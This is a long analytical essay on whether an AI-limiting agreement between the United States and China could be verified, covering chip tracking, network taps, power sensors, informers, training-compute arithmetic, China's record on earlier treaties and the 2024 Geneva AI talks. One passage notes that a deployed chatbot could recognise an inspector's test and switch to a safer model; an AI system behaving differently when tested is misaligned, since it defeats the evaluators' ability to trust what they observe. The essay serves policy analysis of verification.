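Building and maintaining an offshore data center would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables it would need. Large training runs also break down often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour, and many repairs require a person to unplug something. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would do better to use an old mine or a building that looks like an ordinary factory, where staff could reach the machines easily and chips could arrive in normal deliveries.

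A secret data center would be easiest to spot during construction. The hardest to detect would therefore be one that a government finished and filled with untracked chips before signing an agreement.

### What declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they must find out what it is doing without learning everything its owner knows. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, or largely independent ways of checking compliance, so that one can catch what another misses. They drew on published research and 18 interviews with experts. They give few cost estimates but are frank about what isn't ready.

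The chips themselves could be used to record their work. A feature called secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software, which could create the record and sign it so that nobody could alter it. No other layer would give such a clear view. But the United States might have to rely on chips designed by a Chinese company, and China on American ones. Such security features have also often proved weak. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security rating. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced some of the necessary features, but Baker and colleagues expect the current versions to be hackable. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

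Inspectors could instead attach network taps, separate devices that read the data passing between chips or servers and compare it with what the owner declared. Both governments could examine the design, and engineers could fit some versions to existing chips. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but they would require redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine. Even a tap between servers could fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it would have to sample the data. Baker and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to confirm from such data that the chips ran only the declared program.

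Researchers have since made some progress on a simpler version. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all traffic in and out of a data centre as hashes, short codes that change if the data changes but don't reveal the data. The inspector keeps the timestamped hashes. If there is a dispute, the owner has to show that the declared work matches the hashes. The method applies only to data centres the inspector already knows about.

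Analogue sensors would measure things like power and temperature. Inspectors would check whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used, and would rerun randomly chosen pieces of that work on separate, secure computers to see whether the results match. But power consumption is a poor guide to useful computation, since a chip may achieve anything from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its theoretical speed depending on the task. A small secret project could go undetected within the margin of error. Precise measurement might require millions of sensors. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but would make cheating easier.

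Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that avoids some of this. A training run spread across many chips moves far more data between them than answering customers' questions in text does. Inspectors could let groups of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but give each group only a slow connection to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code, and engineers could probably set this up with minor changes to existing equipment.

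The other three layers rely on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, and Baker and colleagues propose giving such employees a safe way to report violations. Staff would regularly visit an office that the inspectors controlled, and everyone would stay for the same length of time so that their employer couldn't tell who had talked. Rewards and offers of asylum might encourage reporting. Interviews are similar, but might also catch people who try to conceal a violation but contradict one another. National intelligence agencies can work without the other country's consent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from them. However, other countries cannot easily check an intelligence agency's evidence.

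These methods are cheap and could start almost at once. Baker and colleagues say that nobody knows how well the methods would work, because a government could assign a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched team. An engineer in China who reported such a project would be taking a serious risk. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

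The six layers give less assurance than their number suggests, because a government can cheat where only some of them apply. Baker and colleagues themselves warn that a system is only as good as its check on the easiest way to cheat. Sensors and taps may make it very hard to misuse a declared data centre, but that gives a government a reason to use an undeclared one. The technical layers deal with hidden sites either by tracking chips from the factory or by making chips that block forbidden work. Neither helps much with an ordinary chip that somebody bought three years ago and put in a mine. In the first years of an agreement, finding such chips would depend mostly on informers, spies and satellites.

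### Research and use

Inspectors could detect some research on algorithms, because testing a new method at scale takes many chips, but not an idea or a small experiment on a few machines. Interviews might show that a well-known group had stopped publishing or had moved to a military institute. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for verifying an agreement and found that only two, both co-written by Scher, include monitoring where researchers work. A ban on research would be harder to verify than a cap on training, and no tool seems likely to change that soon.

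The use of finished models could be only partly monitored. Anyone can test a public chatbot, though a dishonest company might recognise the test and switch to a safer model. Inspectors would learn nothing from such tests about a model that an intelligence agency used for hacking, or that a company used only for its own research. One approach that Scher and Thiergart consider promising is to keep a model inside its data centre and watch the centre closely, but this would not work if somebody had already taken a copy.

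### How big a secret site would have to be

Arithmetic helps to show how much these gaps matter. An H100 training a model does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is roughly 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. The time a training run takes is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

The superintelligence treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29 days on 1,000 of these chips and about five years on 16. Other proposals set the limit as high as 10²⁷ FLOP.

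| H100s at the secret site | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | How visible the site is if nobody disguises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | about 5,000 years | Not visible from outside |
| 100 | 10 months | about 800 years | Looks like a container with air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | Cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Satellites would probably find it |
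| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months | Very hard to miss |

A government could therefore break the lower cap in a month at a site that satellites would probably miss. It would need only about one in a thousand of the Chinese chips that Epoch AI couldn't trace to a company. It could also divide the chips among several buildings, since methods for training across distant sites are improving. A cap of 10²⁷ is far easier to police, because a run that large needs either a conspicuous site or many years. But it permits runs a thousand times as large, so it is safe only if models trained within that limit are not dangerous.

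McGuire's objection is therefore right about small violations of a strict treaty, but a small violation would not necessarily be a breakout. At the rate used here, 54 days on Meta's 16,384 chips comes to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or thirty times the lower cap, and Meta released the model it trained on them in 2024. A secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would break the treaty but would not, on its own, get anyone near the best models of 2026. According to Baker and colleagues, the leading developers were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. A secret project that tried to match them from scratch would be large enough that satellites and spies would have a good chance of finding it.

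A violator could, however, take a powerful model it already had, or had stolen, and train it further instead of starting from scratch. This needs much less computing power, so the treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for it. A hundred H100s could reach that limit in 29 days. An agreement signed after developers had built very capable models would therefore be considerably harder to verify than one signed before.

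### Why the site keeps shrinking

The figures in the table are for one type of chip and today's algorithms. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, and chips double in speed every two years. After two years, about 56 new chips could do in a month what now takes 1,000 H100s a month, and after four years about three new chips could do it.

These rates are illustrative, and an agreement might slow both. If it stopped the supply of faster chips, a cheat limited to old ones would need 12 chips after four years rather than three. If it also restricted large experiments, algorithms might improve more slowly, although Koopmanschap and Barten note that nobody has worked out by how much.

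If the cap stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, better algorithms will also eventually let a company train a dangerous model legally. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and inspectors would have to find smaller sites each time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searching for hidden chips to become unworkable before tracking new chips or monitoring declared ones does. Baker and colleagues accept that no such system can work indefinitely. They think its purpose is to give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

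That is a significant concession to the race camp but does not justify McGuire's use of "impossible". A limit that inspectors could enforce for five or ten years would be worthwhile if researchers used the time to learn how to control more powerful AI. If they didn't, the world would face the same problem later, with more people able to cheat.

### Whether imperfect checks are worth having

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as the chance of catching a serious one in time is high enough to make cheating too risky. In the earlier invented example, where leaders saw no danger in the AI itself, the required chance was 40 percent. Hawks often show that a check can fail and then treat it as worthless, but several weak methods together can reach that level. If informers had a 20 percent chance of exposing a secret project in time, spies 20 percent and satellites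 10 percent, and the three were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 42 percent.

Assuming independence makes detection look more likely than it is, because a government careful enough to hide a building from satellites will also be careful about whom it employs. No one has measured the real chances of detection either. The calculation therefore shows only that individually poor methods might be enough together.

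How quickly a violation is detected matters as much as how likely it is to be detected. A month-long training run could finish before a yearly inspection. But a secret programme also requires collecting chips, preparing a building, recruiting staff and carrying out many experiments, and every month of this work gives investigators another chance to discover it. If the programme needs two years to produce anything decisive, discovering it after eighteen months is early enough. But almost no inspection system would be quick enough if the programme needs only six weeks because the cheat already has an AI that can improve itself.

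The evidence will often be ambiguous too. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government that suspects a violation should first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspected site, and in extreme cases demand that the other side switch off its chips during the investigation. A refusal would be informative, as it is in nuclear inspections. Still, a president with a half-convincing intelligence report would have to decide whether to abandon an agreement over it, and a government that was cheating might count on the president to hesitate.

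McGuire's own argument implies that verification is inadequate at present but possible. He thinks China would be far more likely to keep an agreement if the United States had a much larger lead, because China would fear that superior American models would help Washington catch violations. Chip tracking and inspections would also make detection more likely, whatever the size of the lead.

Those inspections would also expose secrets, which may be a greater obstacle than the technology. To check a training run properly, inspectors have to examine the code, the data and the model, which companies most want to protect. The United States would have to open its own data centres to inspection as well as visiting China's, at a time when it accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. Chinese officials would have similar fears about American spies, particularly in data centres also used for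 military work.

Baker and colleagues propose a partial remedy, secure computers that both sides guard, where an automated test could examine a model and release only a pass or a fail. Nobody has yet built such a system and shown that it could withstand a major intelligence agency. A less intrusive option, also partial, is to limit how many AI chips each country may own. Inspectors would have to find and count the chips but would not need to know what they were used for, so neither side would have to reveal its models or its code. However, the limit would restrict chips for medical research as tightly as chips for superintelligence.

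## China's record on earlier agreements

The United States would need fewer inspectors for an AI agreement if China had usually kept earlier agreements. McGuire writes that China's record of abiding by the arms control commitments it does make "is poor". He gives no examples, but other critics of cooperation do.

In *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, cite a 2006 technology agreement between China and the United States that put an American reactor design, the Westinghouse AP1000, at the core of China's nuclear power programme. Over the next decade, they write, groups tied to the Chinese government stole technical designs and other data from Westinghouse, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They also accuse China of helping sanctioned oil products reach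 North Korea after voting for UN sanctions on the country, and of building coal plants while making climate pledges. They expect China to break any AI agreement it signs, "probably flagrantly", and then demand more concessions in return for complying.

Amodei took a milder view in an interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk in early 2025. He said that China had not always kept its climate commitments and that the record was "some mix of yes and no". He expected much the same of agreements on AI, but guessed that they might make things 10 percent safer and thought that was well worth having. China's national market in emissions permits fits his description. Xi announced it in 2015, but trading only began in 2021.

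American prosecutors backed the claim of theft from Westinghouse in 2014, when they charged five Chinese military officers with hacking and named the company as a victim. But the reactor deal, unlike a limit on AI, was meant to give China technology. The case is better evidence that China will take what it can from a partnership than that it will secretly exceed a limit. The coal plants are weaker evidence still, because de la Bruyère and Picarsic don't name a pledge that China broke by building them.

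### Weapons

The best official source on McGuire's charge is the U.S. State Department's annual report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). The department uses "violation" when it has determined that a country broke a legally binding agreement, and "concern" when it has reason to think a country may have done so but the facts or the law remain uncertain.

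In the April 2025 edition, the department accused Russia and North Korea of violating the ban on biological weapons but expressed only concerns about China. It also did not list China among the countries whose nuclear activities worried it under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, China has fewer obligations under that treaty because it is allowed to keep its nuclear weapons.

The strictest weapons checks China has accepted are probably those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or keeping chemical weapons. Members declare their relevant facilities, and international inspectors visit them. China had received 710 inspections by March 2025, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

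American suspicions, however, are about military laboratories. The U.S. State Department wrote in its *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) that it could not certify China's compliance. It reported that scientists at a Chinese military institute had shown interest in military uses of drugs such as fentanyl, and that others were studying animal venoms and marine toxins. Such research can also have peaceful uses. China replied that its police do not use fentanyl, but it opposed a 2021 decision by the convention's members against spraying such chemicals for law enforcement.

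The department put China in a different category from Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria, which it certified as breaking the convention. Newspapers do not always make this distinction. The Washington Times (2025), reporting the following year's finding, said that China appeared to violate the convention, which is a stronger claim than "cannot certify".

The Biological Weapons Convention gives opponents of cooperation a much stronger case. It has no inspectors. Members promise to send one another information every year, but many don't. The U.S. State Department believes that China had an offensive germ weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and China reportedly made weapons from anthrax, plague and ricin, among other agents. China joined the convention in November 1984, so if the assessment is right, it broke a binding treaty for several years.

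China has submitted information under the Biological Weapons Convention every year since 1989 without mentioning a biological weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, repeats that the country has consistently stood for the complete prohibition of these weapons. Some forty years after China joined the convention, the US State Department says it still does not have enough information to tell whether China ever destroyed its old programme. An AI agreement without inspections could likewise leave the United States unable to tell whether China had complied.

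China's promise not to test nuclear weapons is voluntary, because the treaty banning all such tests has never come into force. In China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), published in July for the promise's thirtieth anniversary, a commentator praised it as showing restraint, reliability and responsibility. Five months earlier, a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, had accused China of breaking it. According to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he gave a UN-backed conference in Geneva what he called newly declassified details of an underground explosion in 2020.

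The Washington Times (2026) reported that a seismic station in Kazakhstan detected the blast, although some arms control experts had doubted the American claim. Other countries can use seismometers to monitor for tests without China's permission. But a small explosion is hard to identify from a distance, and nobody has the right to inspect the site without a treaty in force.

In 2000, China promised not to help other countries develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that coordinate their missile exports, and the regime has no verification system in any case. According to a May 2026 Congressional Research Service report, summarised by The Washington Times (2026), the Chinese government has stopped transferring complete missile systems, but Chinese companies and other organisations have continued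 to sell missile-related goods. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) notes that the United States sanctioned three of them in 2021 for supplying Iran, North Korea and Syria.

It is unclear how much of this trade Beijing approves of and how much it fails to stop. The difference would not matter much for a limit on AI, because if a Chinese company secretly trained a forbidden model, the danger would be the same whether or not anyone in Beijing had known.

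McGuire's word "poor" is defensible but harsher than the official American findings. The State Department is also not a neutral judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition of the department's survey, published in 2020, for offering little evidence.

### Hacking, islands, trade and the ozone layer

The agreement closest to the present dispute is about stealing technology. In September 2015, Obama and Xi said that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying on governments. They also set up a dialogue on cybercrime, to meet twice a year and review how well each side answered the other's requests for help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September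 2015 State Visit*. The agreement provided for no inspections, but American companies and the security firms they hired could see who was breaking into their networks.

Nine months later, security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping the promise (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016). The main evidence came from one security company, FireEye. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted break-ins by 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for its government. The break-ins fell from 60 or 70 a month in 2014 to fewer than ten by late 2015, as Lawfare noted.

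But the fall began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye offered several explanations. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own purposes. Researchers had publicly exposed Chinese hacking units. The United States had charged the five officers, and in the weeks before Xi's visit the press reported that it was preparing sanctions. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in America, Europe and Japan after the promise. FireEye saw only part of the activity, mostly through its own customers, so some hackers may have become harder to spot.

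According to the US government, the improvement did not last. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against technology companies and said that China had broken its promise. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and because relations were already bad, the threat of sanctions had less force than it had at the time of the 2015 visit. The promise probably did some good for two or three years, but pressure seems to have done more.

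At the same press conference, Xi discussed the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where China was building artificial islands on reefs. He said, in the interpreter's words, that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" (USC US-China Institute, *Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, Joint Press Conference, September 25, 2015*). The remark surprised American officials, who quickly tried to build on it, but the Congressional Research Service said at the time that its meaning was unclear.

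Within three years China had put hangars, radars and, according to American officials, missiles on the islands. Hawks often cite this as a broken promise. China says that the islands are its own territory, that the weapons are defensive, and that Xi had stated an intention, not a commitment. The last point is a thin excuse, since he must have known how his audience would hear it. Verification was not the problem, because anyone could buy satellite pictures of the runways. The United States withdrew China's invitation to a naval exercise and later restricted trade with some of the construction firms, but China kept the bases.

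The Phase One trade agreement of January 2020 was even easier to check, because both countries publish trade figures. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at the 2017 rate, but the figures showed that it bought none of the extra. The pandemic, which began as the two sides were signing, explains part of the shortfall. When the two years ended, the United States kept its existing tariffs but did not add new ones over the missed targets.

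The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required China to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling more slowly than expected since about 2012, so somebody had to be making it again. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the new emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Foam companies were using the banned gas because it was cheap. Chinese authorities disputed the scale of the problem but raided factories, and by 2019 emissions had dropped back.

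In this case, observers detected the violation from outside China, and the government stopped it. The government had little to lose by doing so, because the violators were small companies and the state gained little from them. Detection also took about six years, from the first rise in emissions to the public finding. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, but a breakout in AI might be complete within months.

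### When China has complied

The table includes both legally binding and non-binding promises, sorted by whether outsiders could check them and whether breaking them was advantageous. One is the 2024 statement that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. Nobody can check that promise, but neither country has an obvious reason to break it.

| Promise | Could outsiders check? | Did breaking it pay? | Result |
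|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons ban | Yes at declared sites, barely in military laboratories | Unclear | No proven violation; American concerns about research |
| Biological weapons ban | No | Yes, if China wanted the weapons | Probably broken in the 1980s; unclear since |
| No nuclear tests | Partly, with seismometers | Possibly | One alleged test, which some experts doubted |
| No help with nuclear-capable missiles | Only through intelligence | Yes, for the sellers | Complete systems stopped, other sales continued |
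| No commercial hacking | Partly, by the victims | Less once sanctions threatened | Sharp fall, then a relapse by the American account |
| No militarisation of the Spratlys | Yes, by satellite | Yes | Broken in plain view |
| Phase One purchases | Yes, with trade figures | The penalty was slight | Targets missed by a long way |
| CFC-11 ban | Yes, with air samples | Only for some factories | Broken by companies, then enforced |
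| Human control of nuclear weapons | No | Probably not | Nothing known |

China's record on these agreements is mixed. It let in chemical weapons inspectors, stopped exporting complete missiles and shut down the foam makers. "China breaks unverified agreements that require it to give something up" is a more accurate summary than "China breaks agreements". Advocates of cooperation would like the narrower claim to be true, because the remedy would then be better inspections. It fits the biological weapons case well, but not the Spratlys or the purchase targets, where China's actions were publicly visible.

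In both cases, discovery did China very little harm. In the earlier invented example, a country caught cheating ended up with 0. If its rival instead responded so weakly that the cheater kept 80, while undetected cheating was still worth 100 and compliance 60, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would be (100 − 60) / (100 − 80), or 200 percent, which is impossible. Even perfect inspections won't prevent cheating if a country that is caught still does better than one that complies.

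The commercial hacking case suggests that the threat of a penalty can work even when checks are patchy. China had reason to expect sanctions, and hacking fell. A better summary of the record might therefore be that China tends to break promises when it gains from doing so and expects no serious penalty. That would be true of many governments, so it is less damning than McGuire's version. But it gives no more reason to expect China to keep an agreement that carries no penalty.

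Nine cases cannot prove even that. Agreements that went wrong are better remembered than China's routine compliance with rules on air traffic or international post, which could make its record look worse than it is. Undetected cheating would have the opposite effect, because a list like this one would count it as compliance. Concluding afterwards that cheating must have paid because China cheated also risks circular reasoning. Most importantly, none of these promises involved anything close to the decisive military advantage that Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence. A government that gave up commercial hacking to avoid sanctions might not give up that advantage for the same reason.

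### Arms control as a "struggle"

McGuire also cites what Chinese officers write for one another. He says leading military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

The word "struggle" comes up repeatedly in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that 35 scholars at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote for Chinese officers. Nuclear arms control is, according to the textbook, "an important means of fighting for and protecting nuclear superiority" for the large nuclear powers, and officers should choose their methods in the "arms control and disarmament struggle" according to China's security and development interests. Kulacki (2015) translated these passages in *The Chinese Military Updates China's Nuclear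 Strategy* for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

The same textbook is much more favorable to arms control than McGuire's summary suggests. It credits arms control with helping to prevent nuclear war and reduce military spending. It calls arms control an important trend that suits China's nuclear policy, and says China should make a proper effort and take on its share of responsibility. But it advises against haste. Because China's forces were small and a mistake could hurt it badly, the textbook says China should build up its strength before joining serious negotiations. McGuire gives the United States almost the same advice about AI, to extend its lead before negotiating.

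The textbook recommends keeping "an appropriate degree of ambiguity" about the size of China's nuclear force and how it would retaliate, because an enemy that has to guess is easier to deter. By this reasoning, secrecy helps a weaker country defend itself. A China with far fewer AI chips than America might therefore want to hide exactly how many it has, which ought to worry anyone planning inspections.

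A guide from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, warns that the textbook is "not a bible of Chinese strategic thinking". But the attitude isn't confined to nuclear weapons. Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order* quotes a Chinese general, Ye Zheng, who described making rules for cyberspace, including arms control, as a "security struggle". It is reasonable for McGuire to expect that the military would see limits on AI in the same way.

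In *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, Hiim and Trøan (2021) found that Chinese suspicion had hardened over the previous decade. Many Chinese strategists saw American proposals as a trap that would lock in American superiority and make China look at fault if it refused. Hiim and Trøan considered this view too cynical but not baseless, since American officials had made few specific offers that would benefit China. They put China's stockpile at the time in the low 200s, compared with about 3,800 American warheads. They thought Beijing might negotiate if Washington was willing to discuss missile defence, which China fears could stop the missiles that survive an American first strike.

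Not all Chinese experts draw the lesson from Soviet history that McGuire describes. In *大国竞争中的军备控制与全球战略稳定*, a study of the American and Soviet negotiations, the scholar Wu Riqiang argued that the two countries reached effective agreements because they recognised how close the Cuban Missile Crisis and false alarms had brought them to nuclear war, and that these agreements kept the world broadly stable. McGuire gives a similar account of the crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests within nine months of it, and he thinks Chinese leaders are more sceptical partly because they never went through anything similar.

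### The American record

Chinese officials can answer the charge by citing agreements that the United States has left. At the 2015 press conference, Obama called China critical to the talks that produced the nuclear deal with Iran, and both presidents said that every party should carry it out in full. The United States left the deal in 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying. It has joined and left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice. It also withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory to check on military forces, and from the treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles, after accusing Russia of cheating.

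Ling Shengli of China Foreign Affairs University, quoted by Hiim and Trøan, concluded that the United States keeps only treaties that serve its interests. Ling could now also cite Trump's order to resume nuclear testing. Trump gave the order in October 2025, before a meeting with Xi, according to Peach (2026) in a bulletin of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The United States had not carried out a test explosion since 1992.

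Hawks can fairly reply that leaving a treaty openly is usually legal and gives the other side warning, while a country that cheats in secret still benefits from its rival's restraint. The U.S. State Department also maintains that the United States complied with all its arms control obligations in 2024, though this is the government's assessment of its own conduct.

Leaving an agreement to limit AI, however, could differ little from cheating on it, since America could announce its withdrawal and start training the same day with its lead intact. Chinese negotiators who remember the Iran deal would have to ask whether the next president would keep the agreement, and inspections would not protect them against a sudden withdrawal.

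### What refusing to sign proves

China's arms control record is also short. It has accepted bans on chemical and biological weapons, but it has never agreed to limit its number of nuclear warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads and is making more, and Peach expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. When the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026, the United States demanded that China join the next one. China has publicly rejected negotiations on a three-way treaty, according to AFP's *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal* (2026).

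China's short record is a reason to be unsure what it would do, but hawks consider its refusals evidence of how it would act. An analyst writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, argues that China is building up its arsenal to expand its power at America's expense and would not give up that aim for the sake of stability. Someone who thinks this will expect China to treat AI the same way, because AI promises even more power.

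China's history of refusing limits is fairly persuasive evidence that it would not sign one on AI, but much weaker evidence that it would break one it had signed. A government that planned to ignore its agreements would have no need to spend years refusing them, so China's refusals suggest that it expects to be constrained by what it signs. This reasoning doesn't apply to agreements nobody can check, such as the ban on biological weapons, because a government can sign those without giving anything up.

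China was also far behind when it refused, and signing would have committed it to staying behind. The hawks would say that China is in the same position in AI, and they are right that this makes an early deal harder. But how far a limit locks in a disadvantage depends on its terms. Equal caps on warheads set well above 600 would not have constrained China at first, and the Americans would have had to make all the cuts.

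Faint signs suggest that Beijing's position on nuclear weapons may be shifting. After meeting Xi in May 2026, Trump said that he had received "a very positive response" on denuclearisation, but that nobody had committed to anything. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, in Arms Control Today, pointed out that the Chinese foreign minister's statement did not mention nuclear arms control. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that by October the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, an idea the Trump administration was pushing. If China agreed to the visits, it would give up some of the ambiguity that its military textbook recommends, and the hawks would have to explain why it might not do the same for data centres. If China refused, their forecast would look better.

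## Whether talks give China time and technology

China has long avoided negotiating over its nuclear weapons, but McGuire says it has wanted a dialogue on AI safety for some time. He thinks Beijing hopes to use the dialogue to get the technology it needs to catch up with the United States.

Hawks who make this complaint often combine three claims. They say that Chinese negotiators use safety talks to seek relief from export controls, that American participants give away useful technology, and that China would use an American slowdown to close the gap. Each claim needs different evidence, because China could ask for chips at every meeting and never get any, an American engineer could reveal a useful method without being asked, and talks alone don't slow anyone's research.

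### What happened in Geneva

Most of the evidence that China uses safety talks to seek chips comes from the first official talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to hold talks six months earlier in Woodside, California.

According to McGuire, the United States sent leading technical experts, who outlined the dangers both countries faced, while China sent diplomats, who complained about export controls. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* cites people familiar with the talks who said the Chinese officials refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted the controls.

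China didn't send only diplomats to the talks. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists participants from China's foreign ministry, its science and industry ministries, its internet regulator and its economic planning agency, though it doesn't show how much the officials from outside the foreign ministry knew about AI. The head of the delegation, Yang Tao, was a diplomat who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, whereas the two leading Americans, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, worked on technology policy.

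According to the Chinese foreign ministry's own account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, both sides described the risks they saw and what they were doing about them, and China wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules. The account mentions American restrictions in one sentence, which says that China took a "stern stance" on them. If this is accurate, the Chinese delegation did discuss safety. But a foreign ministry would probably describe the day this way even if its delegates had spent most of it on chips, so the four attendees are better sources on how the time was divided. In *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, the state newspaper Global Times blamed Washington's "obsession" with treating AI as a competition.

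The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. Before the meeting, a US official had said that policies to protect American technology were not up for negotiation, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* reported that American officials also ruled out technical collaboration. The Chinese delegates were therefore protesting against a policy that the US had already refused to discuss, which may have wasted the Americans' time but was unlikely to get China any chips.

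People involved explain the failure differently. Center blames China's "scripted" style of diplomacy, which he told ChinaTechNews does not work for a subject as new and fluid as AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials were less worried because they expected AI to spread through the economy in practical uses, so misalignment seemed abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in human-level AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claimed. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that the heads of leading Chinese companies complain about their shortage of computing power.

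Both delegations might have done better with a different mix of people. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that each country send senior officials together with technical experts. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, which advises Washington to talk but sign nothing, criticises the Trump administration for apparently repeating China's mistake by putting Treasury Secretary Bessent in charge.

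### Why no second round followed

China remained open to talks on AI after Geneva. In August 2024, Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, for two days in Beijing, and the Chinese account of their meeting said the two countries would arrange a second round on AI. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* translates the passage. It is unclear why the round did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025.

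After that, the dialogue lapsed at least partly because of the American side. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue it, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". They changed their minds in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

The two countries also reached their one agreement of that period without trading chips for safety. Biden and Xi announced the agreement, on human control of nuclear weapons, in Peru in November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says Washington rejected such a trade in 2024 and should reject it again. The nuclear agreement required little of China, but it shows that export controls hadn't made every agreement impossible.

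### Whether China still wants the chips

Beijing may be losing interest in linking AI talks to chip supplies. An adviser to the Chinese government told ChinaTechNews in September 2026 that Beijing might no longer need the link, because Chinese companies had released so many impressive models since April. Trivium China had drawn a similar conclusion from the May summit in *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026), after the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed chip controls. American accounts differed, though, and an analysis from Fudan University quotes a statement that the subject "did come up".

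Trivium's explanation is that the export controls have become useful to Beijing, because China wants to make its own chips and the controls push Chinese companies towards buying domestic ones. Beijing had even been restricting imports of American chips. If this is right, Chinese negotiators have less reason to use a safety meeting to demand Nvidia's products, but Washington also has less to gain by offering them.

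China has not needed safety talks to get chips, either. Washington agreed to sales of the H200 chip during a period when the two governments held no official AI talks. In an interview summarised in Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026), Greer said that by May 2026 it was up to China whether its companies bought the chip.

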